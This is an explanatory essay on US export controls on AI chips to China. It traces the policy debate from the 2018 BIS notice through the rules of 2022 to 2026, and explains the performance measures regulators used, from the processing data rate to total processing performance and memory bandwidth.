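Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now makes a version of this argument about AI chips. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. In April he had said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026).

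Feith objects that Huang's measure of success is too narrow. American companies also sell cloud services, AI models and applications. Chips sold to China could help Chinese firms compete with these companies in other countries.

China may also refuse to become dependent. It had received no H200s by April 2026, four months after Trump approved the sales. Feith suggests that some officials in Beijing may want to force Chinese laboratories to rely on Huawei, although he thinks others may have been holding out for better American chips. Unlike the Soviet planners of the 1970s, who had largely stopped developing an alternative, the Chinese government is paying for one.

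### From a lead of some years to the largest possible lead

For decades the United States aimed to stay ahead of its rivals by a limited margin. On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first AI chip rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, dropped that aim for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He said that the old "sliding scale" had required the country to stay "only a couple of generations ahead", but that in these technologies it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

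Under a sliding scale, a computer that is too advanced to sell this year may be acceptable in a few years, once American users have something better. A rising cap, like the one Nixon adopted in 1974, fits this approach. If the aim is the largest possible lead, even an old chip can be worth withholding if it would help the buyer advance. The buyer's intentions also matter less, because a purely commercial company can narrow the gap as well as an army can. Sullivan's formula sets no target, so officials cannot use it to tell when a control has gone far enough.

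He gave controls a second purpose, drawn from the restrictions that the United States and its allies had placed on Russia earlier that year. He said controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and, over time, even degrade their battlefield abilities. Earlier controls had mostly aimed to prevent a rival from gaining something.

*As Large of a Lead as Possible* (Klumpp and Hensing, 2024) calls the speech an explicit departure from relative advantage. Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama, calls the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

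Sullivan's speech was only a partial break with earlier policy. The United States already restricted some commercial technology to protect its advantage, as well as goods meant for military use, according to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023). Sullivan changed how large an advantage the government wanted. Several think tanks had proposed tighter limits on China's chip supply between 2019 and 2021, and a CSIS columnist had predicted the change several weeks before the speech (*Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag*).

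Sullivan did not want to end trade with China. In October 2024 he said it would be a mistake to return to "the Cold War paradigm of almost no trade" (Medill on the Hill, *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade*, 2024). At least for computers, that exaggerates how little trade there was during the Cold War, because CoCom approved many exceptions in the 1970s.

The Trump administration has moved partway back to a sliding scale. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for that market, but it reversed the decision in July. In December it agreed to allow sales of the more capable H200 but still withheld Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips.

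Whether that preserves a lead depends on which chips the H200 is compared with. It is older than the best American chips, but Feith compares it with what Huawei can make and calls it far beyond anything China can produce at scale.

### Supporters and opponents

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is one of the AI industry's best-known supporters of strict controls. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting millions of chips. He expected that without them China would be unable to match the most powerful models of the United States and its allies, at least for a time.

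Anthropic has a commercial interest in a ban, which would hold back its Chinese competitors in AI and could leave more chips for American buyers. Chips are scarce, and Anthropic needs large amounts of computing power.

Members of both parties in Congress want tighter controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records a hearing on 3 December at which senators questioned Huang about the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "our national security was jeopardized". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for years to increase Nvidia's profits.

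Feith described the work on a package of export control bills as notably bipartisan. One bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would write limits on the most capable chips into law. It would also require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving sensitive licences, which would make it harder for a president to trade chips for concessions.

Nvidia makes the chips, so it has a clear interest in selling them. After halting its shipments, the company left Chinese data centre revenue out of its next quarterly forecast. Yet Huang told the committee that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country. He and Feith both want the United States to lead, but they disagree about whether selling chips to China extends or shortens that lead.

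Some policy analysts object for other reasons. The article from CNAS, a Washington think tank, doubted that the United States could contain China's technology with controls it imposed alone. Klumpp and Hensing, writing for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, recommended an approach they thought would give American security and prosperity a more stable foundation.

### Do chips decide what AI can do?

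Feith expects compute to be the decisive factor in the AI competition between the United States and China. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), a paper by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, on how AI companies might pace their own development, contains evidence for and against that claim. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Yet he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

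The two statements are compatible because a developer uses compute for much more than the final training run. Researchers also need it to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process:

software progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

In this model, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's research compute and equal research labour advances at about 35 per cent of the rival's speed. To keep up, it would need roughly six and a half times as much labour. The exponents are one modeller's choice, but in any model of this kind a shortage of chips slows the search for better algorithms.

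Better algorithms can still make up for part of a shortage of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a fiftieth of the leader's compute could reach a given level of capability a little over two years later, provided its algorithms were as good as the leader's. Feith's highest estimate of Huawei's output was a fiftieth of American production. Chinese laboratories have more compute than Huawei supplies, so their delay should be shorter. On these assumptions, the controls provide a lead of some years, but only while they maintain the gap in compute.

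The estimate depends heavily on whether a rival can get the same improvements. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. Chip controls would not stop a Chinese laboratory from using the same published methods and data. But the largest experiment used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, a ten-millionth of the 10<sup>26</sup> that Kaplan mentions.

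Results at that scale may not carry over to large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) explains that many improvements help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. A laboratory short of chips may therefore gain less from such an improvement, even if it knows about it.

After initial training, developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from Kaplan's data, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The compute used in initial training is therefore a poor guide to what a finished model can do. But reinforcement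 learning also needs chips, so a laboratory cannot rely on it to escape a shortage.

Amodei had already answered the objection that better algorithms would make chip controls pointless. He argued in the 2025 essay that when training becomes more efficient, companies usually spend the savings on a more capable model. If that holds, a more efficient Chinese laboratory will want as many chips as before, and it will lose more capability for each chip the United States withholds.

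## From supercomputers to AI chips: the proposals of 2018 to 2022

The Commerce Department first considered export controls on AI in 2018, when it was at least as interested in software as in chips. By October 2022 the government had decided to focus on hardware. Some of the researchers who argued for that change knew how supercomputer controls had worked out in China and cited that case mainly as a warning.

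### The 2018 notice

In November 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, a request for public comment before any proposed rule. BIS was beginning the search for "emerging" technologies that Congress had ordered that August in the Export Control Reform Act, and it listed 14 broad fields, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight.

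AI was second on the list, with eleven examples. Most were branches of research or kinds of software, such as computer vision, speech processing and game playing, and the last was "AI chipsets". BIS asked the public how to define an emerging technology, how far other countries had developed each one, and how controls would affect American leadership.

These questions mattered a lot to Chinese buyers. Under the act, any technology that Commerce identified would need an export licence for at least the countries under a US embargo. That included arms embargoes, and China has been under a US arms embargo since 1989. Under the rules, sharing controlled technical data or source code with a foreign national in the United States also counts as an export. A control on computer vision could therefore have required an American company to get a licence before a Chinese engineer joined a project in that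 field, although BIS did not propose to restrict published basic research.

BIS did not seek to change the controls on technology already described on the Commerce Control List. The list already included high-performance computers, so the review left the old supercomputer rules unchanged. BIS did not mention those rules or CoCom in the notice.

The software examples led to few controls. In January 2020 BIS imposed one on a narrow kind of AI software that automates the analysis of satellite images and other geographic data.

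### From software to machines

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, answered the notice in January 2019. In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, CSET's director, Matheny (2019), advised BIS not to control AI software or, for now, AI chips. He recommended controlling the equipment used to make the chips.

Matheny objected to software controls on practical grounds. Software is easy to copy or steal, and lawyers would struggle to define which algorithms, datasets and trained models a rule covered. He expected that under a vague rule, careful researchers would share too little and reckless ones would exploit the ambiguity.

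His colleague Flynn (2020) developed the argument in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* by separating general software, such as Google's TensorFlow, from specialised software, such as a surveillance system. Flynn compared libraries like TensorFlow to a machinist's shop, in which developers build tools for particular jobs. Companies give these libraries away and want them to spread, so nobody in the industry has a reason to help enforce a ban. Specialised software is easier to control because its maker wants to prevent copying, but Flynn thought existing rules already covered it.

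Chipmaking equipment has almost none of these problems. Flynn's main example was the lithography machine, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. One Dutch company, ASML, made a few dozen of the most advanced machines a year, at about $116 million each. Such a machine would be hard to hide from inspectors, and copying a stolen one would take years of experience. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold more than 90 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment.

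Matheny and Flynn based their arguments about chips on a supercomputer case. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors to Chinese supercomputing centres. China then fitted its TaihuLight machine with processors of its own design, and in 2016 TaihuLight became the fastest computer in the world. Both men concluded that controls on AI chips would prompt China to make substitutes, and that its chip industry would gain the money and experience that American companies lost.

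Flynn suspected that American equipment had made the substitution possible. According to one source he cited, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had produced the TaihuLight processors. SMIC imported much of its equipment from the United States, and until 2016 it belonged to a BIS programme that exempted approved Chinese buyers from the normal licence review. If SMIC did make the processors, the United States had refused China a chip while supplying the equipment to make its replacement. Flynn therefore wanted strict controls on equipment first, and broad controls on chips only later, if at all.

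TaihuLight is limited evidence for what would happen with AI chips. The Chinese state needed about 41,000 processors for one prestigious machine and could ignore their cost, whereas an AI industry needs millions of chips at prices companies can afford.

Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, turned the advice into a strategy. Democracies would keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial use, to weaken its incentive to make its own, but would withhold the equipment needed to make them. They could then refuse chips to the Chinese military or surveillance agencies, and those buyers would have no other supplier.

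Khan and Flynn estimated that such a policy would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, from 3 per cent to 0.2 per cent. They assumed that China would lose all its more advanced capacity because it could not maintain the foreign machines it already had.

American rules were much looser than this at the time. Khan (2020) found in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* that the Commerce Control List did not require a licence to export graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI, to China. The government usually approved licences for equipment that was on the list. The strict controls applied to particular buyers, such as supercomputing centres and the telecommunications company Huawei.

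In January 2021, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) set out a fuller plan, which now included AI chips. Khan proposed that the United States and its allies require companies to report who bought these chips and how many, and vet large purchases of cloud computing. He also wanted them to refuse chips to the Chinese state, the military's partners, supercomputing organisations and human rights abusers. They would still permit ordinary commercial sales, because he thought a broad ban "could severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry".

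### The commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Matheny was one of its 15 members. According to a January 2020 account by the law firm MassPoint, the commission already wanted controls to protect American and allied advantages in hardware, "in particular in semiconductor manufacturing equipment".

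The final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2021, made recommendations similar to CSET's. It called on the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to align their licensing and refuse China the most advanced lithography machines by default. For high-end AI chips, it recommended reporting requirements and controls on harmful uses but did not propose a general ban.

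NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) came out in the same month as Khan's plan, so their similarity doesn't show which group influenced the other. CSET had argued for equipment controls two years earlier, and Matheny contributed to both groups' work.

The commission also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Sullivan rejected this "sliding scale" approach eighteen months later, when the White House went further than the commission had advised.

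NSCAI's *Final Report* opens its executive summary by stating that "no comfortable historical reference" captures what AI means for national security. The commissioners rejected comparisons to the stealth bomber and the race to the moon. They were writing about AI as a technology, so the remark is weak evidence of how they regarded older export controls, but it does not support the idea that they took CoCom as their model.

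### The controls on Russia

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and BIS imposed new export controls the same day. Exporters needed a licence to send Russia anything in categories 3 to 9 of the Commerce Control List. Category 3 is electronics and category 4 is computers, so the requirement covered fairly ordinary chips and computers as well as the fastest ones. BIS would refuse most applications. It made an exception for consumer devices, such as phones and laptops, that went to private individuals.

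BIS also applied the foreign direct product rule to all of Russia. The rule extends American controls to goods that foreign factories make with US technology or equipment. In 2020 the government had used an expanded version against Huawei, which required any chip factory in the world that used American equipment to get a licence to supply the company. Khan noted that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC complied, and he expected every advanced factory to need American equipment for the foreseeable future.

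Allies could avoid the new rule by adopting similar controls. The first list exempted 32 countries, including Britain, Japan and every European Union member. This gave Washington something like the united front it had once had in CoCom, but without a committee or vetoes.

### The letters to Nvidia and AMD

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia. The requirement took effect at once and also covered systems containing the chips, as well as any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both calculating speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in GPUs, received a similar letter that affected its MI250 chip.

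BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. The public learned of the letters because Nvidia disclosed its own in a filing to investors. Nvidia said that about $400 million of expected sales to China that quarter were at risk and that it did not sell to customers in Russia.

The government said it was acting because of the risk of military use, or diversion to it, in China and Russia. American rules already restricted exports for military use in both countries, and BIS had tightened them in 2020. But Khan thought those rules probably did not cover GPUs. The letters closed that gap for two companies' best chips, but they bound only their recipients.

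### The October rule

BIS announced a general rule on 7 October 2022, which CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls "the most expansive export control action in decades". It had three main parts:

- **Chips:** Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip above a set level of performance, or any computer that contained one.
- **Supercomputers:** They also needed one for a much wider range of goods if they knew that the goods would go into a Chinese supercomputer.
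- **Chipmaking:** BIS restricted equipment, and the help of American citizens and residents, for Chinese factories able to make advanced chips.

Foreign manufacturers came under the rule too, since BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to the chips and to goods for supercomputers.

The first part replaced private letters with a published threshold that applied to every exporter and every buyer in China. Selling an A100 to a Chinese bank or online shop required an American licence, just as selling one to a weapons laboratory did. BIS would presume denial for most applications.

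The Atlantic Council's *US China Semiconductor Standoff* (2023) discusses the rule together with the CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress had passed two months earlier to subsidise chipmaking in the United States. Khan had recommended combining subsidies with restrictions. CSIS (2025) describes the controls as "the reversal of nearly 30 years of trade policy", which would mean the older policy began around the time CoCom closed.

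The rule followed Khan's 2021 plan in some respects and went well beyond it in others:

| | Khan's plan | October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Refuse them to dangerous users and permit commercial sales | Require a licence for every buyer in China |
| Supercomputers | Refuse chips to supercomputing organisations | Restrict goods for any Chinese supercomputer above a set size |
| Chipmaking equipment | Refuse it to advanced Chinese factories, together with allies | Restrict it at once, without waiting for allies |
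| Foreign-made chips | Use the foreign direct product rule sparingly | Apply it to AI chips and supercomputers |
| Cloud computing | Vet large purchases | Leave it uncontrolled |

Some technical details also match. Khan suggested that governments could identify advanced AI chips by their non-planar transistors, which partly stand up from the chip's surface. BIS used the same feature as one test of whether a Chinese factory was advanced. But the feature is a standard dividing line in the industry, so officials could have chosen it without reading Khan.

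CSET's researchers had access to the people who made the policy. Matheny joined the White House staff in 2021, although he left a few months before the October rule. Tarun Chhabra, another CSET fellow, ran the technology office of the National Security Council, and Khan later worked there. CSET therefore probably shaped the emphasis on equipment, but its access doesn't explain why the government rejected its advice to keep selling chips to commercial buyers.

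### What came from the Cold War

The October rule's legal authority and the layout of the control list both come from the Cold War controls. The authority passed through a series of statutes from 1949 to the 2018 act. The layout dates from 1991, when CoCom reorganised its industrial list and put electronics in category 3 and computers in category 4. The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Commerce Control List kept those numbers, so BIS numbered AI chips 3A090 and computers containing them 4A090.

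The controls BIS placed under those numbers were new and had no equivalent on the Wassenaar list. BIS gave "regional stability" as the reason for them, rather than "national security", the reason it gives for items on that list. The older entry for high-performance computers stayed in force alongside the new ones.

American control over foreign-made goods also has Cold War roots. The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, and Galeev and Sastry note that the United States was the only one of CoCom's 17 members to control re-exports, meaning shipments of its goods from one foreign country to another. But the Huawei case of 2020 is a much closer precedent for the way BIS used the rule in October 2022 than anything from the Cold War.

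Deliberate borrowing is harder to establish than legal descent, because it requires evidence that someone knew the precedent and used it. The CSET papers contain three clear examples. One is the TaihuLight case, which Matheny, Flynn and Khan all cited. The other two are in the endnotes to Khan's 2021 paper. He suggested that the United States and Japan use their old agreement on supercomputer exports as a "template for future cooperation" on chipmaking equipment. He also cited a 1986 CIA study, which estimated that the Soviet Union would have fallen another decade behind in chips without Western technology. Khan inferred that equipment controls could have succeeded with stricter enforcement.

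These examples show that the researchers knew some of the history, but none of the examples involves CoCom's limits on computer speed, and neither Matheny nor Flynn mentions CoCom. The researchers took TaihuLight as a lesson in what to avoid. BIS partly followed that lesson in October 2022, when it restricted equipment and chips at the same time, but nothing in the public record ties that choice to TaihuLight.

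There is less evidence that the officials themselves modeled the 2022 rules on the Cold War controls. In his September 2022 speech, Sullivan mentioned the older policy only to abandon it, and he praised as a precedent the controls imposed on Russia seven months earlier. Galeev and Sastry, who trace the AI chip controls back to CoCom, report that think tanks in both China and the United States have compared the two. But they cite no memo, interview or speech in which someone who worked on the 2022 rules took CoCom as a model. Without such evidence, the claim that the drafters copied the Cold War controls is a guess.

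Several similarities have simpler explanations. CSET's central argument, that equipment matters more than finished products, closely resembles the advice of the Pentagon task force that influenced the 1979 act. But Matheny and Flynn did not cite the task force. They based their argument on market shares, prices and the difficulty of copying the machines. Anyone who asks how to keep a rival from making its own chips is likely to think of the factories.

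Khan's proposal for a small group of chip-producing countries to align their licensing also sounds like CoCom. He wanted it because Wassenaar had 42 members, including Russia, and was likely to be slow. He cited a similar proposal from the American semiconductor industry's trade association.

The August 2022 letters put China and Russia under the same limit, much as Nixon had done in 1974 as part of his opening to Beijing. The letters covered both countries because American rules on military use already named both. Six weeks later, BIS wrote the October rule for China alone, because exporters to Russia had needed a licence for everything in categories 3 and 4 since February.

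## How a controlled computer is measured

A company that wants to export a computer has to know before shipping it whether it needs a licence. Since the 1970s, American officials have mostly decided this by rating each machine's computing power with a single number and setting a limit on that number.

No single number fully describes a computer, because which of two machines is faster can depend on the program. One may be faster with short numbers and the other with long ones. Officials usually can't test a machine on the program that worries them, because it may be a secret weapons code or one that nobody has written yet. Instead they use theoretical peak speed, which a manufacturer can calculate from the design. It is the number of operations per second the hardware could perform if it never had to wait for data.

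Peak speed overstates the speed users get in practice, more on some machines than on others. Since the 1970s, the United States has used four main measures of peak speed, which differ mostly in which operations they count and how they account for processors that work together.

### Processing data rate

Nixon's 1974 cap used the processing data rate (PDR), which estimates how many bits (0s and 1s) of instructions and data a processor can process per second. An exporter took a standard mix of instructions, added up the bits in the instructions and the numbers they used, and divided the total by the time the processor needed. Fixed-point instructions, which handle whole numbers, had a weight of 0.85 in the mix. Floating-point instructions, which scientists use for very large and very small numbers, had a weight of 0.15. The exporter then repeated the calculation with fixed-point arithmetic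 alone and used the higher result.

This method gave little weight to fast scientific arithmetic. Suppose a processor handles the same number of bits in fixed-point and floating-point instructions, but takes one microsecond for each fixed-point instruction and four for each floating-point one. The fixed-point result is higher than the mixed one, so it sets the PDR. If engineers make the floating-point instructions four times faster, the mixed result only rises to match the fixed-point one, so the PDR stays the same, even though a program made up entirely of floating-point work would run four times as fast.

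In later versions of the definition, the rate of a computer with several processors sharing one memory was the full rate of one processor plus 0.75 of the rate of each of the others. The IBM 370/158 that Intourist wanted had a PDR of 43, so two such processors sharing a memory would have had a PDR of about 75, not 86.

PDR was never the only test, and one version of CoCom's computer item also covered memory size and how fast data moved around the machine. In 1985, Commerce officials cautioned that they would still have to judge computers case by case under CoCom's new formulas because so many qualifications could apply, according to *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*.

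New processor designs made the processing data rate (PDR) ambiguous. A pipelined processor starts one instruction before it has finished the last. If each instruction takes four steps but one finishes at every step, the time per instruction can be counted as four steps or one, which changes the PDR fourfold. *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (Lawrence, 1989), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, examines pipelining and other problem cases, including attached coprocessors and several kinds of parallel machine.

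Congress had meanwhile tried a simpler unit in a 1988 trade act, which defined a supercomputer by how many millions of floating-point operations it could perform per second (Johnston, 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*).

### Composite theoretical performance

By May 1991 CoCom was measuring computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the full method, which has three steps.

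The exporter first finds the calculating rate, R, of each "computing element", typically an arithmetic unit. The second step adjusts that rate for word length (WL), the number of bits in each number the unit works on:

theoretical performance (TP) = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

The factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers, two-thirds for 32-bit numbers and one-half for 16-bit numbers. A unit that performs 100 million 32-bit operations per second therefore scores about 67 MTOPS. The exporter calculates a score for every word length the unit supports and keeps the highest.

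In the third step the exporter adds up the elements, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub> × TP<sub>2</sub> + … + C<sub>n</sub> × TP<sub>n</sub>

If the elements share a memory, every C is 0.75. If they have separate memories, each one adds less as the machine grows, because large groups of processors are harder to keep busy:

| Position of the element | C |
|---|---|
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 |
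| 33 to 64 | 0.60 |
| 65 to 256 | 0.45 |
| Above 256 | 0.30 |

Slow links between the elements reduce C further. If an element's links carry 10 megabytes per second, half the reference speed of 20, its C is half the listed value. The second to twelfth elements are exempt from this reduction if they score more than 50 MTOPS each.

If a computer has 100 single-element processors, each with its own memory and rated at 100 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), their scores add up to 10,000 MTOPS. The computer's composite theoretical performance (CTP) is 5,965 MTOPS with fast links between the processors and 3,445 MTOPS with links of 10 megabytes per second. Interconnect speed, the rate at which processors exchange data, thus affected a computer's export status long before the AI chip rules.

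Cheap processors soon undermined CTP. By the end of 1995, Johnston writes, the measure was on the verge of becoming obsolete because buyers could reach supercomputer speeds with widely available parallel technology. An industry association had complained that users could assemble mid-range workstations into supercomputers like "a Lego set". The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* reports that computer companies told Congress MTOPS no longer reflected the technology, and that some people wanted a measure in teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second).

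BIS came to agree, finding that the sound and video instructions added to ordinary microprocessors inflated the measured scientific ability of these systems by as much as a factor of two. These instructions perform many short operations at once. A 16-bit operation counts half as much as a 64-bit one, so a chip that can do four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation gets twice the score, even though a physicist who needs 64-bit numbers gains nothing.

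### Adjusted peak performance

The measure that replaced CTP for computers in 2006, adjusted peak performance (APP), leaves out short operations altogether. It counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long. The exporter finds the peak rate R of each processor and adds up the weighted results:

APP = W<sub>1</sub> × R<sub>1</sub> + W<sub>2</sub> × R<sub>2</sub> + … + W<sub>n</sub> × R<sub>n</sub>

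The weighting factor W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. The score is given in weighted teraflops. A vector machine with a peak of one teraflop scores 0.9, and a non-vector machine needs a peak of three teraflops to match it.

BIS chose these weights partly because vector supercomputers performed better on some important applications. It called the 0.3 "a rough approximation". The weights also suited what the government could realistically control. Chinese engineers had already built some of the world's fastest computers by linking ordinary processors, whereas vector machines were expensive special orders. Giving ordinary processors less weight let BIS concentrate on vector machines.

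Officials had considered other replacements since 1999, from counting processors to including memory and interconnect speed, but rejected them because the terms were hard to define or because manufacturers would have had to disclose more of their confidential data. APP leaves out combinations of computers joined by an ordinary local network, so a user can link many machines without creating one computer with a high APP.

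The 64-bit rule suits physical simulation, where small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI models tolerate rounding much better, and developers train and run them mainly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, even if it is fast at AI work.

The measure can rank AI chips in the wrong order. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs up to 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 5.85 with the weight of 0.3. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, is about seven times faster at 16-bit operations, but it performs only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second and so scores 0.39, a fifteenth as much.

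Chip designers have been moving in this direction for years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their 64-bit speed doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years. At those rates, 16-bit speed grows about 127-fold in a decade and 64-bit speed grows 6- to 29-fold. A limit set in APP would therefore miss most of the progress that matters for AI.

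### Total processing performance

The October 2022 rule rated chips by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Companies complained that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in 2023 with a more exact version, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

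MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these steps make up most of an AI model's computation. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. An exporter can therefore usually multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

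An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The H200 performs 989.5 trillion, which gives a TPP of 15,832, the same figure as in Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The H20, which Nvidia designed to stay under the limits, performs 148 trillion and has a TPP of 2,368.

Recent Nvidia chips can skip part of the work when at least two of every four numbers are zero, which can double the speed advertised on their data sheets. BIS tells exporters to ignore this increase and use the speed for ordinary calculations.

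Both CTP and TPP adjust for word length, but short operations count for less in TPP. A 16-bit operation counts half as much as a 64-bit one in CTP, a quarter as much in TPP, and not at all in APP. CTP and TPP probably share this adjustment because both are used to compare processors that work with numbers of different lengths.

The older entry on high-performance computers still uses APP, which measures all the processors in a computer, while TPP measures a single chip. The same machine can exceed both limits.

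### Interconnect speed and chip size

In 2022 the control applied to a chip only if its calculating speed and the rate at which it could exchange data with other chips were both above set limits. Training a large AI model can take thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and slow links leave the chips idle for more of the time.

Because the control applied only to chips that met both conditions, a designer could escape it by lowering either figure, and slower links hurt the product less than slower arithmetic. CSET explains that Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, its chips for China, to stay below the interconnect limit. BIS concluded that chips not covered by the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

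In October 2023 BIS removed the interconnect test from the text of the rule. However, the published document also includes a reply to a commenter in which BIS wrote that it was retaining the test.

Without that test, Nvidia could no longer avoid the limit by slowing a chip's links, but it could still divide a powerful chip into several small ones. BIS therefore added performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

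The area includes only the logic parts that have non-planar transistors, the kind found in advanced chips. An A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. If a designer split it into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below the A100's, but its density would still be about 6.0 and it would remain controlled.

The density test, however, applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. If the designer cut the A100 into four, each piece would have the same density but a TPP of 1,248, so it would fall outside the control. A buyer would need four times as many chips, with more links between them, to get the same peak performance.

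### Memory bandwidth

TPP also doesn't measure memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory. Bandwidth matters most when people use a finished AI model, because the chip has to read through the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, to produce each new word or part of a word.

A model with 50 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 100 gigabytes. An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second from memory, enough to read the whole model 48 times. Each pass through the model takes roughly 100 billion operations, so the chip's arithmetic units could complete about 9,900 passes in the same second. Memory speed therefore limits how fast the chip can serve a single user. An operator can use more of the arithmetic capacity by serving many users at once, because each reading of the parameters then produces a word for every user.

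The imbalance has grown. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's chips doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At that rate, bandwidth increases about eightfold in a decade, compared with 127-fold for 16-bit arithmetic speed.

Memory bandwidth puts the three chips in a different order from TPP and performance density:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
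|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4.8 |

The H20 has less than half the A100's TPP but twice its memory bandwidth. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* calls the H200 "six times more powerful" than the H20, which is roughly right for arithmetic, since the H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. But the H200 has only 1.2 times the H20's memory bandwidth, so the H20 is much better at running models than its TPP suggests.

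American officials had noticed this by April 2025, when they blocked sales of the H20. Nvidia told investors that the licence requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth.

The January 2026 rule made memory bandwidth a published criterion for reviewing licence applications, though TPP and performance density still determine whether an exporter needs a licence. BIS now reviews an application to sell a chip to China case by case only if both the chip's TPP and its "total DRAM bandwidth" are below set limits. According to JD Supra, this bandwidth is the combined speed of all the connections between the chip and its DRAM, the chip's main working memory.

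Exporters who want this case-by-case review also have to report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the memory packaged with it and its peak power use. In 2006, one argument against measuring memory and interconnect speed was that manufacturers would have to supply more data. By 2026 BIS required those figures, along with checks by an independent American laboratory on samples from each shipment.

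### What peak speed leaves out

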